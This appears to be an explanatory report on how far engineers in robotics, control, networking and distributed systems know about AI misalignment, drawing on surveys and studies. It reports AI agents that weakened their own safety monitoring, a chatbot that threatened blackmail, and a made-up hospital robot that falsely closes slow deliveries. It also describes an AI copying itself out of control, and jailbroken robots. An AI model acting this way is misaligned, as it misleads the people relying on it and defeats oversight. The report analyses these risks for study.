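# Awareness of AI misalignment among robotics, control, networking and distributed-systems engineers

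## What is misalignment, and which engineers outside machine learning build autonomous systems?

An AI system is misaligned when it competently pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment," dates the phrase to around 2016, when it circulated among researchers worried about far more capable future systems. Most work on the subject since then has come from machine learning.

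Autonomous machines also need engineers from outside machine learning. Roboticists combine bodies, sensors and software into something that can do a job. Control engineers design systems that keep a motor at the desired speed or an aircraft on the desired course by measuring the error and correcting it many times a second. Network engineers move data between machines, and distributed-systems engineers write the software that lets many computers behave as one dependable service. These four are the adjacent fields. Their products go into autonomous systems, though most of their members never train a model. There is little direct evidence of what these engineers know about misalignment, so much of the answer has to come from indirect signs such as papers, courses and professional rules. Interpreting those signs requires a fairly strict definition of misalignment.

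### Misalignment and its neighbours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on the context. A system can have this propensity for a long time before anything goes wrong. The report's example is a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which counts as misaligned because nobody intended such output. Many ordinary software bugs would also meet this loose definition.

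*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines misalignment more narrowly, limiting it to cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias that a model learned in training and harm that it doesn't try to hide. The definition excludes plain mistakes. The paper's example is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

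Some people are uneasy about saying that a machine "pursues" something. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, some participants objected that AI has no goals of its own and that the harm comes from human values imprinted on the model. Another participant called any action outside human intention the pursuit of a goal, whatever produced it. Engineers can probably ignore this dispute, because they can use "pursuing" in the same limited sense in which a control engineer says that a thermostat has a set point, without implying that it has wishes. The study also names two ways in which misaligned behaviour arises during development. In reward hacking, a system earns its training reward in a way its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but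 departs from it elsewhere.

An invented example helps distinguish misalignment from related problems. A hospital runs a fleet of delivery robots, and one of them is supposed to bring a box of antibiotics to a top-floor ward by nine o'clock. At nine, the box is not there. Here are five possible explanations.

- Malfunction: a wheel motor burned out in the lift.
- Poor performance: the robot misread a sign and took the box to the wrong ward.
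- Misuse: an employee told the robot to bring the box to the loading dock, and stole it.
- Insecurity: an outsider broke into the system and sent the robot a forged order.
- Misalignment: the robot worked perfectly and dropped the job. Its developers had rewarded it for the share of open jobs that it finished on time. In training it learned that the status "recipient unavailable" closes a job without penalty, and it now gives that status to deliveries that involve a long wait for the lift.

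Each of these problems has its own remedy. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping the risk from equipment malfunction acceptably low. Its practitioners list the ways parts and software can fail, estimate how likely and how severe each failure would be, and add backups or automatic stops until the remaining risk is tolerable. In the misaligned robot no part has failed, so such a list would not include the problem. A misused robot still does what its user asks, so alignment does not prevent misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly even increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people ask will also obey people who want to do harm. On insecurity, *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which robots built on language models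 inherited those models' weakness to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

The ward is short of antibiotics in all five cases, so a nurse who knows only about the shortage cannot tell which one has happened. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none, so inferring misalignment from a bad outcome turns the word into a catch-all for failure. The causes can also mix. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's control, which is both misalignment and misuse.

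### Two cases from late 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The recall documents show eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Nobody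 was hurt and there were no collisions. The company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

Whether the November incidents were misalignment depends on their cause, and the best evidence on that comes from an earlier run of similar incidents. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's July account to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes, one or both of which may apply. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. By 29 June every affected car had new software that improved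 recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, but the November incidents still happened.

A car that fails to recognise a construction zone is performing badly. Wrong priorities are harder to classify, because a system can weigh hazards wrongly and still act skilfully on those weights. But the designers wanted the cars to avoid both sorts of hazard, and nothing in the July filing suggests that the cars were skilfully achieving something nobody wanted. The classification would change if engineers had found that the software recognised the closures and entered them to shorten the trip. The spring incidents are therefore better described as performance failures rather than misalignment, and applying that description to November is an inference from the spring incidents.

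A better candidate for misalignment comes from software. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary tasks had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company had not determined why.

Jha and colleagues separate "harms from incompetence" from "harms from misdirected competence" because greater competence reduces the first and may worsen the second. A car that recognises cones more reliably will enter fewer closed lanes, but a more capable hospital robot might only get better at choosing which deliveries it can drop without anyone noticing. Misalignment, in the sense used here, falls under misdirected competence.

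### The hospital robot, layer by layer

The robot that drops slow deliveries is the work of several teams, and each of them would meet its behaviour in a different form.

The planner is at the top. In a recent machine it may be a robot foundation model, a large model trained on varied data that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Perlo and colleagues describe one family of these models as treating control like text prediction, with the model continuing a mixed sequence of images and words. Many industrial robots have no such model and lack the autonomy for this kind of problem. Machine-learning engineers train the planner, quite possibly at another company. Roboticists choose it, collect demonstrations for it, connect it to cameras and wheels, and test the result. They are the best placed of the four groups to notice a misaligned plan, because they can watch the robot roll up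 to the lift, wait a few seconds, turn round and report that the nurse was unavailable. But if their test suite scores closed jobs, this robot will score well, and someone will have to ask why it reports so many absent nurses on the top floor.

Next, the controller receives a path and a speed from the planner and calculates, many times a second, how hard to drive each wheel. Control engineers build it, and their logs of that morning would show that the robot followed its path to within a few millimetres and braked smoothly for a patient on crutches. The controller handled the turn away from the lift like any other path. The controller may include a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would take the robot outside a set of safe states. If the planner had learned to save time by racing down a crowded corridor, the filter would have slowed the robot, whatever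 the reason for its speed. The filter would not have stopped the robot from abandoning the antibiotics delivery, because its safe states describe positions and speeds, and the robot can abandon a delivery without leaving them.

Commands and status reports travel over the hospital's network. Network engineers deal with delays, lost data and intruders, and they have good tools against the forged order in the insecurity case. A cryptographic signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the message is true. The false report of an absent nurse looks like normal traffic to a network engineer, because it comes from a genuine robot, correctly signed and on time.

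The last layer is the fleet service, which distributed-systems engineers build. It assigns jobs to forty robots, records the outcomes and keeps running when one of its servers crashes. Much of these engineers' work is making several servers agree on a single record. Here the servers all agree that the job is closed, but the record is wrong. Engineers can also help most at this layer. It holds every robot's history, so an engineer who compared "recipient unavailable" reports by floor would find the pattern in an afternoon. The fleet service's engineers also decide what a robot may do without permission, and a rule that only a nurse can close a delivery would remove the loophole without changing the model. But they can make the problem worse if the service gives more work to the robots with the best closing rates, because that favours the behaviour the hospital wants to stop.

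A fleet of robots can cause harm even when no single planner is at fault. Perlo and colleagues imagine a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. Shah and colleagues use a separate category, structural risk, for harms that arise from many interacting parties and that changing one system's alignment would not have prevented. A distributed-systems engineer who studies such jams is doing useful safety work on a problem other than misalignment.

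So a misaligned plan can pass through three of the four layers without seeming unusual. Whether the people who build the layers should look harder for such plans is disputed.

### Four grades of engagement

Engagement is what a community does about a concern. It has four grades, and different evidence bears on each.

| Grade | What it amounts to | Evidence that bears on it | How that evidence can mislead |
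|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Engineers can say what misalignment is | Surveys and interviews | A question about "AI risk" may draw answers about job losses or hacking |
| Mentioning | The idea turns up in papers, talks or lectures | Texts of papers, conference programmes, course outlines | A sentence in an introduction commits nobody to anything |
| Researching | People study its causes, or build and test remedies | Methods and results of papers, dedicated workshops | A small group can publish a lot while the rest of the field ignores it |
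| Being required | A rule obliges engineers to consider it | Professional codes, accreditation criteria, technical standards, submission rules | A rule may speak only of harm in general, or go unenforced |

A professional code is a professional society's ethical rules for its members, and accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that a degree programme meets set criteria. A field can reach a higher grade without reaching the lower ones. For example, it could have a dozen specialists in misalignment while thousands of its members have never heard the word, and a society could require its members to consider a risk that few of them could describe.

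Work on "safety" does not by itself reach any of these grades. Engineers studied the safety of robots for decades before large models arrived, and Perlo and colleagues list some of the mathematical tools that resulted. Most of this work addresses malfunctions and mistakes. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment because mistakes involve no adversary, so standard practices such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. They consider severe harm from AI mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of their plan. Engineers in a field could therefore publish many papers on collision avoidance without ever having considered misalignment, though some of those papers might still be useful against it. As a second line of defence, in case training fails to produce an aligned model, Shah and colleagues propose treating the AI as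 an untrusted insider and applying monitoring and access control borrowed from computer security. Distributed-systems engineers have long built monitoring and access control for other reasons. The usefulness of these tools is evidence of what the field could contribute, but is little evidence of what its members worry about.

"Ethics" is an even looser label. The harms that Perlo and colleagues collect for robots include lost privacy, displaced workers, discrimination and unclear liability. A study of how delivery robots affect hospital porters' jobs is ethics research, but its findings would hold even for a robot that did exactly what its designers intended. Progress on one concern also doesn't always carry over to another. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to stop language models from making things up. People worried about misinformation will welcome this work, but people worried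 about AI takeover may object to it unless it comes with other safeguards, because it makes the system more competent, and the system may then be better at evading oversight.

The word "alignment" is also an unreliable guide. Jha and colleagues cite papers that "align" a vision model so that it describes pictures accurately. Under the definition of alignment behind such work, any system that falls short of the best possible performance is misaligned, including Waymo's cars. Meanwhile, a roboticist may spend years on robots that exploit flaws in their reward without ever using the term. A keyword count will therefore include irrelevant work and miss relevant work. Work is about misalignment if it deals with a capable system that pursues the wrong goal even though its parts work, its users are honest and intruders are shut out.

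## What do surveys show about these engineers' views of AI risk?

Researchers have polled AI specialists repeatedly over the past decade, but usually found respondents through AI papers and conferences. Robotics, control, networking and distributed-systems engineers could take part only where their work overlapped with AI, and the results seldom show how these engineers answered.

### Who received the questionnaires

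The largest of these surveys comes from University College London. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, took their names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. They gathered 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 under four subject labels: artificial intelligence (cs.AI), machine learning (cs.LG), computer vision (cs.CV) and computation and language (cs.CL). In June 2024 they emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors. A month later they had 4,260 usable responses, about 4.3% of the number of invitations. (The response rate they give, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the questionnaire.)

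arXiv has other labels for robotics, systems and control, networking, and distributed computing, and authors can list one paper under several. A roboticist who trained a neural network to pick up cups, and listed the paper under both robotics and machine learning, could have received an invitation. A colleague who designed the gripper and listed that paper under robotics alone could not, unless another paper brought the colleague in.

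Engineers who publish under a machine-learning label are presumably more likely than their colleagues to have come across misalignment, so the sample probably tilts towards awareness. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and only 32 said it did not involve AI at all. The sample also leans heavily towards research, since 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The survey could not have included an engineer who maintains the controllers in a bottling plant and never posts a paper.

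*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a narrower group. The survey went out in October 2023 to people who had published the year before at five AI conferences or in one machine-learning journal, and 2,778 replied. None of the six venues is in robotics, control, networking or distributed systems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a similar objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, saying that the list left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

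The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The vast majority of the 475 respondents gave AI as a primary field. The report's examples of other fields range from neuroscience to economics and include no branch of engineering. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 36% answered those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on hype. People who choose to answer questions about safety probably already think about it, so answers on that theme would be a poor guide even to the views of the society's own members.

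Luye Bao and two colleagues surveyed AI scientists they found through Web of Science, an index of journal articles, and wrote only to each article's corresponding author. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the results, 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. "Risk" here is very general, so a scientist afraid of mass unemployment could be in the same group as one afraid of misaligned agents.

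Two smaller surveys asked researchers how familiar they were with AI safety. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, polled authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2019. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed mostly NeurIPS authors, along with doctoral students, professional contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship programme.

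| Survey | Where the names came from | Responses | Question closest to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | arXiv papers under four AI labels | 4,260 (4.3% of invitations) | The one thing about AI that most worries you |
| Grace and colleagues | Six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | How important the alignment problem is, after an explanation of it |
| Bao and colleagues | Indexed AI articles | 2,352 (8%) | Risks and benefits of AI in general |
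| AAAI | The society's community | 475 | Ethics and safety, for those who chose the theme |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML papers | 524 (17%) | Familiarity with AI safety, broadly defined |
| Field | Mostly NeurIPS papers | 111 (about 10%) | Familiarity with the alignment problem and related terms |

### One worry per person

The University College London team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, or roughly 150 people. Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, accounted for 3.4%.

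The team presents the 3% figure as a corrective to public debate about extinction. The figure is a useful measure of what AI researchers ranked first in mid-2024, but it doesn't measure awareness, because a person can know a risk well and still rank another above it. For example, one respondent wrote of having no fear of a "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" like HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and of worrying instead about people who use much stupider AI for their own benefit. The team counted this answer under malicious use, although the respondent plainly knew the idea of a machine that turns on its users.

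The 4.0% is therefore at best a lower bound on awareness of alignment. Those who named alignment had presumably heard of it, but the other 96% might include anyone from a specialist in reward hacking to someone who has never heard the term.

The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. "Performance", which covers wrong answers and brittle systems, is separate from "alignment and control", which roughly matches the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. But some people who were thinking of misaligned systems may have had their answers sorted under "advanced AI" (2.0%), "disempowerment" (1.0%) or unspecified "safety" (1.6%). Together with existential risk and alignment and control, these three categories add up to 12%, though the share of people is probably lower because one answer could count more than once. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of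 AI?*, Karanam reports doing most of the sorting and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped it. Karanam also found that few of those who wrote about misuse explained what use they had in mind, so "AI could be misused" might refer to a criminal or to a manager who gives an untested system too much authority.

Answers also varied with respondents' expectations about the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, is inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. A control engineer who doesn't expect AGI has little reason to rank misalignment first, even if they have read a lot about it.

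In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. This is consistent with the previous finding, although the two look quite different. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry more about faked videos before the next election. Neither figure measures how many people could explain what misalignment is.

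### How much the question gives away

Grace and colleagues asked about the alignment problem without naming it. Respondents first read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI system will do exactly what it is asked, even when the person asking meant something else. 41% then called this a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

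Respondents had just read an explanation of the alignment problem, so they could answer all of these questions without having heard of it before. The result therefore measures how AI authors react to the idea. It suggests that engineers unfamiliar with the problem might take it seriously once somebody explains it, but the evidence comes from AI authors.

In a question less directly about misalignment, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have certain traits. Of the respondents, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. The AI researchers surveyed thus seem readier to expect something like the hospital robot's false reports than a machine that seizes control. The question is loosely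 worded, though, since an unexpected way to achieve a goal may also be welcome, such as a shorter route to the ward.

Small changes in wording can make survey answers inconsistent. Some respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, while others gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. A comparison of roboticists with AI authors would need to use identical wording for both groups, and even then the gap between their answers would be more trustworthy than either number.

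Some AI researchers objected to the extinction questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the questionnaire and declined to take part because many questions started from a "doomer" perspective and asked people to assume that AI that outperforms humans would arrive. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions named no mechanism for extinction. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's objection matters more for the adjacent fields, because a person who builds delivery robots may have firm views on what happens when a planner learns the wrong goal but no opinion on human extinction.

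Field comes closest to measuring the grade of engagement called knowing. Before reading anything on the subject, respondents rated their familiarity with several terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". For the alignment problem, 33% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 47% said they knew it fairly well or well. Fewer people knew the more specialised terms. For scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. For instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, the figure was 63%.

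Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who claimed to know it fairly well or well, so the share who had heard of it must be higher. People can also hold the idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Unfamiliarity with a term also doesn't by itself show neglect of safety, since 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning courses.

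The sample is small, and about 9% of it are safety researchers, which raises the average familiarity. Even so, in a group of mostly machine-learning researchers, a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. This suggests that engineers further from machine learning probably don't know it better, though that may not hold for some groups, such as roboticists who work with robot foundation models every day.

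Field also found that people who knew the terms were more worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated. The safety researchers could account for part of it, since they know the terms and worry far more than the rest. Worry may also lead people to read more about the research. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and opinions barely moved afterwards. This suggests that if engineers in the adjacent fields are unconcerned, giving them more to read may not change their views.

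The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is much more encouraging. Only 3% of its respondents were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, and 15% were very familiar, meaning they had worked on it. But the survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. By that description, a control engineer who keeps drones steady in wind could claim to have worked on AI safety. Respondents rated value alignment as less important than the American public did, but rated the safety of autonomous vehicles as slightly more important. Even within machine learning, then, concern about safety did not bring equal concern about misalignment.

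Zhang and colleagues also found that 68% wanted society to give AI safety more priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey. They warn that the two surveys defined AI safety differently.

### Roboticists as a separate group

In early 2017, Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reported roboticists' views separately, which the other surveys had not done. The 101 roboticists were either fellows of the robotics society within IEEE, a professional body for engineers, or authors at ICRA, a leading robotics conference. Walsh compared them with 200 authors from two AI conferences and several hundred readers of a news and opinion website.

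Seven of the eight questions asked which of 70 occupations automation would put at risk within two decades. Roboticists picked 29.0 on average and AI authors 31.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The website's readers picked 36.5. The last question asked when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 50% chance of this was 2065 among roboticists, 2061 among AI authors and 2039 among the readers.

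These results don't concern misalignment. A roboticist's forecast of job losses doesn't reveal any view about robots with the wrong goals. But the survey does test whether AI authors' answers are a good proxy for roboticists' answers when roboticists haven't been surveyed. In 2017, they were a good proxy on timing. Researchers who expect artificial general intelligence worry more about alignment, so this gives some reason to think the two groups' worries were also similar.

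The reason has weakened over time. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, AI authors moved their forecast for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. It is unknown whether roboticists revised their views as much. They may have been less impressed by chatbots, which still can't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, or more impressed because they had begun to put such models into robots.

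Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024) invited 29 first-year doctoral students to take part in a study at the University of Genoa, *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, and 21 did. The students read an interactive story about a university drone expert who joins a rescue operation after an earthquake. At certain points they read a short scene and wrote down whether they saw an ethical concern in it and why. The story branched according to their choices, so not everyone saw every scene.

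In the first vignette, a company that funds the expert's drones wants them used in real rescues, although they still have battery and usability problems. Of 21 students, 20 saw an ethical concern. All 20 mentioned risk or safety, but only four mentioned pressure from the funder. In the second vignette, the expert offers the rescue commander landings on water but admits to having little experience with them. Nine of 13 students were concerned. Some of the others thought an honest warning was enough, because the decision then belonged to the commander.

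Five students reached the third vignette, in which the expert has left the spare generators behind and considers borrowing one from the firefighters. Two of them saw a problem. The fourth vignette involves filming that might capture casualties and a plan for a press release. It concerned 19 of 21 students, though ten of them repeated a point about privacy that the vignette itself makes.

The students seem alert to immature technology and privacy, and less alert to reliability, trust and the influence of money. Battistuzzi and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion, but caution that asking students whether a scene raises an ethical issue hints that it does. The story also opens by explaining what an ethical issue is. The study therefore shows what students notice when prompted, and they might notice less in a busy laboratory. The text lists three students with earlier ethics training,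 while the participant table lists four.

None of the vignettes involves misalignment. The drones might fail, fly before they are ready, or film people who don't want to be filmed, but none has learned the wrong goal. In the hospital example, these students would probably have objected to deploying a robot with a faulty motor, but nobody asked them about one that abandons slow deliveries.

### What follows for each field

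These surveys provide almost no information about network engineers' views, because none of them sampled network engineers as a group. Those who use machine learning to predict traffic or detect intrusions may have entered the arXiv sample through a second label, but the published results do not report them separately. Neither the 4.0% nor the lack of a survey is evidence of how concerned network engineers are.

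Distributed-systems engineers are probably better represented, but unevenly. Training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of processors, and the engineers who do this often co-author machine-learning papers. O'Donovan and colleagues invited every listed author, so such an engineer could have received a questionnaire even if their name came late in the list. Someone who works on databases or on keeping services running when servers crash would be much less likely to get one. Any findings about distributed-systems engineers therefore apply mainly to the part of the field closest to AI laboratories.

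The samples may likewise include control engineers who also use machine learning, but they mostly leave out those who tune aircraft autopilots by older methods. Familiarity would be hard to measure even with a proper sample. A control engineer may have watched an optimiser exploit a badly chosen cost function (the formula that scores its behaviour) without ever calling this reward hacking, and would then tick "never heard of it" on a scale like Field's.

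In 2017 a group of prominent roboticists expected human-level AI at about the same time as AI authors did. A few years later, most of a small class in Genoa could recognise a safety or privacy problem when asked to look for one. Many roboticists use computer vision or machine learning and so could have entered the larger surveys, but a breakdown by field might still reveal little. Suppose that 200 of the 3,718 open answers in the University College London survey came from roboticists. At the overall rate, eight of them would have named alignment and control, so few that a difference of two percentage points from everyone else could easily be due to chance. The answers also date from mid-2024, more than two years before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring. No one has measured what share of roboticists could explain misalignment today, though their papers give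 less direct evidence of which harms they think about.

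## How does robotics research treat the harms of its work, and has it taken up misalignment?

Most robotics papers do not discuss how the work might affect society, for good or bad. Roboticists do organise around particular harms, above all physical injury, and some have begun to discuss alignment by name since large models started to control robots. That discussion is still small, and much of the evidence about its size comes from people who want it to grow.

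### Impacts in 50,000 papers

The broadest evidence comes from *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics*, an April 2026 study of nearly 50,000 papers posted under arXiv's robotics label since 2015. The team used DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to check the full text of each paper for mentions of social, ecological or sustainability impacts, and to identify how the work related to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to clean energy. They required a supporting quotation from the paper for each answer.

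About 6% of the papers mentioned a social impact. Ecological impacts and sustainability each appeared in fewer than 2%, and only 33 papers named the UN goals. Robotics grew enormously over the period, from 80 papers in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026, but the shares hardly moved. (The study's discussion section puts social impact below 2% as well, which contradicts its own results.)

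The team checked the method by repeating the classification and by comparing four language models. The models differed in how readily they counted something as an impact, but they produced the same overall patterns. The flat trend is therefore more trustworthy than the 6% figure, which would have changed with a stricter or looser threshold. Neither check compared the models with human readers. The team argues that errors matter little across so many papers. That is true of random errors, but if a model consistently misses a certain way of describing an impact, the error will recur throughout the 50,000 papers.

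The study's main limit for the question of misalignment is that it counts mentions of social impacts, which need not be risks. A paper that promises an exoskeleton to help stroke patients walk would count, and so would a paper with one vague sentence about benefits to society. A careful paper about a robot that games its reward might not count if it never mentioned society. So the share of robotics papers that mention misalignment could be lower or higher than 6%. The study also covers no other field, so it can't show whether roboticists mention impacts less often than, say, chemists.

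The analysis cost about $250, and the team has published its code and data. Someone could fairly easily rerun it to ask the more relevant question of whether each paper describes a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, although people would need to check a sample of the answers by hand.

When robotics papers mention danger, they often mean the danger of the job that the robot would take over. "Dull, dirty and dangerous" is the field's stock phrase for work that robots should do. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) collected 919 papers from 1980 to 2024 that use it. Only 25 (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Others gave a broad category such as "home care" or "space exploration", so the reader has to guess which part of the work is dull and which is dangerous.

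People usually measure danger at work as injuries per 10,000 workers, though Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that official records miss up to 70% of injuries. Only 21% of the papers in the review cited any source for the phrase. The review covers only papers that use the phrase, so it doesn't describe robotics as a whole, but it suggests that many roboticists assume their work is beneficial. It's plausible, though only a guess, that people who seldom spell out a benefit are also less practised at spelling out a harm.

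### Injury, weapons, surveillance and jobs

Roboticists discuss harm in workshops, letters and pledges as well as in papers, and physical injury is their oldest concern. *Building Safe Robots*, a 2025 workshop at IROS, one of the largest robotics conferences, opened with a talk on how much force causes people pain or injury. Another speaker discussed energy budgets, which limit how hard a robot can hit somebody. This work would protect the hospital patient on crutches from a delivery robot, but it doesn't address whether the robot delivers the antibiotics.

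*Open questions in physical AI safety*, an online forum post, argues that robot safety work focuses on the wrong problem. It says that stopping robots from bumping into people is a solved problem, while the decisions of the model controlling the robot have no safeguards. The claim about the model's decisions is stronger than the claim that collisions are solved. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot safety laboratory Convergent Robotics in 2026, note that most jobs in which a robot has to touch things still require fences or similar equipment, because current standards aim to prevent forceful collisions. Fences would not work for a robot that helps a patient out of bed.

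Weapons have drawn the most public protest. In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The next day Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories. They included 14 current or past presidents of scientific organisations, one of which was the IEEE's robotics society. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has since reached 34,378 signatures, but it counts AI and robotics researchers together, so the number of roboticists is unknown.

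Seven years later, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. According to the full text of the pledge, in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), the companies were reacting to individuals who had attached weapons to robots sold on the open market, and they feared losing public trust. They promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

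The letter and the pledge show that prominent roboticists and large companies will take a public position on a harm they recognise, but these efforts have not settled the matter. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue for two more years. In September, Baptista had reported for Reuters that China's defence establishment was speeding up its research into military uses of humanoid robots.

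Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly object to machines that would do what their owners want, which is a different concern from misalignment. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of academics that includes roboticists. Its *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) argues that accuracy is not enough to justify killing, because deciding how much harm is proportionate takes a moral judgement that no machine can make. If the argument is right, it applies just as much to a weapon that follows its commander's intentions perfectly.

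The programmes of two recent ethics events at ICRA, a robotics conference, don't mention misalignment, though a speaker may have raised it. The *Robot Ethics Forum* in May 2025 spent an afternoon on the use of robots for surveillance and their effects on labour. A full-day workshop on robot ethics a year earlier covered privacy, cybersecurity, safety, diversity and the law.

In nearly all these cases the harm starts with a person's decision, such as fixing a gun to a robot dog or replacing warehouse staff. Roboticists who worry about such harms learn to ask who will use a robot and for what purpose. Asking this is useful, but it would not reveal the problem with the hospital robot that drops slow deliveries, because the hospital is honest and its purpose is sensible.

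### What robot foundation models changed

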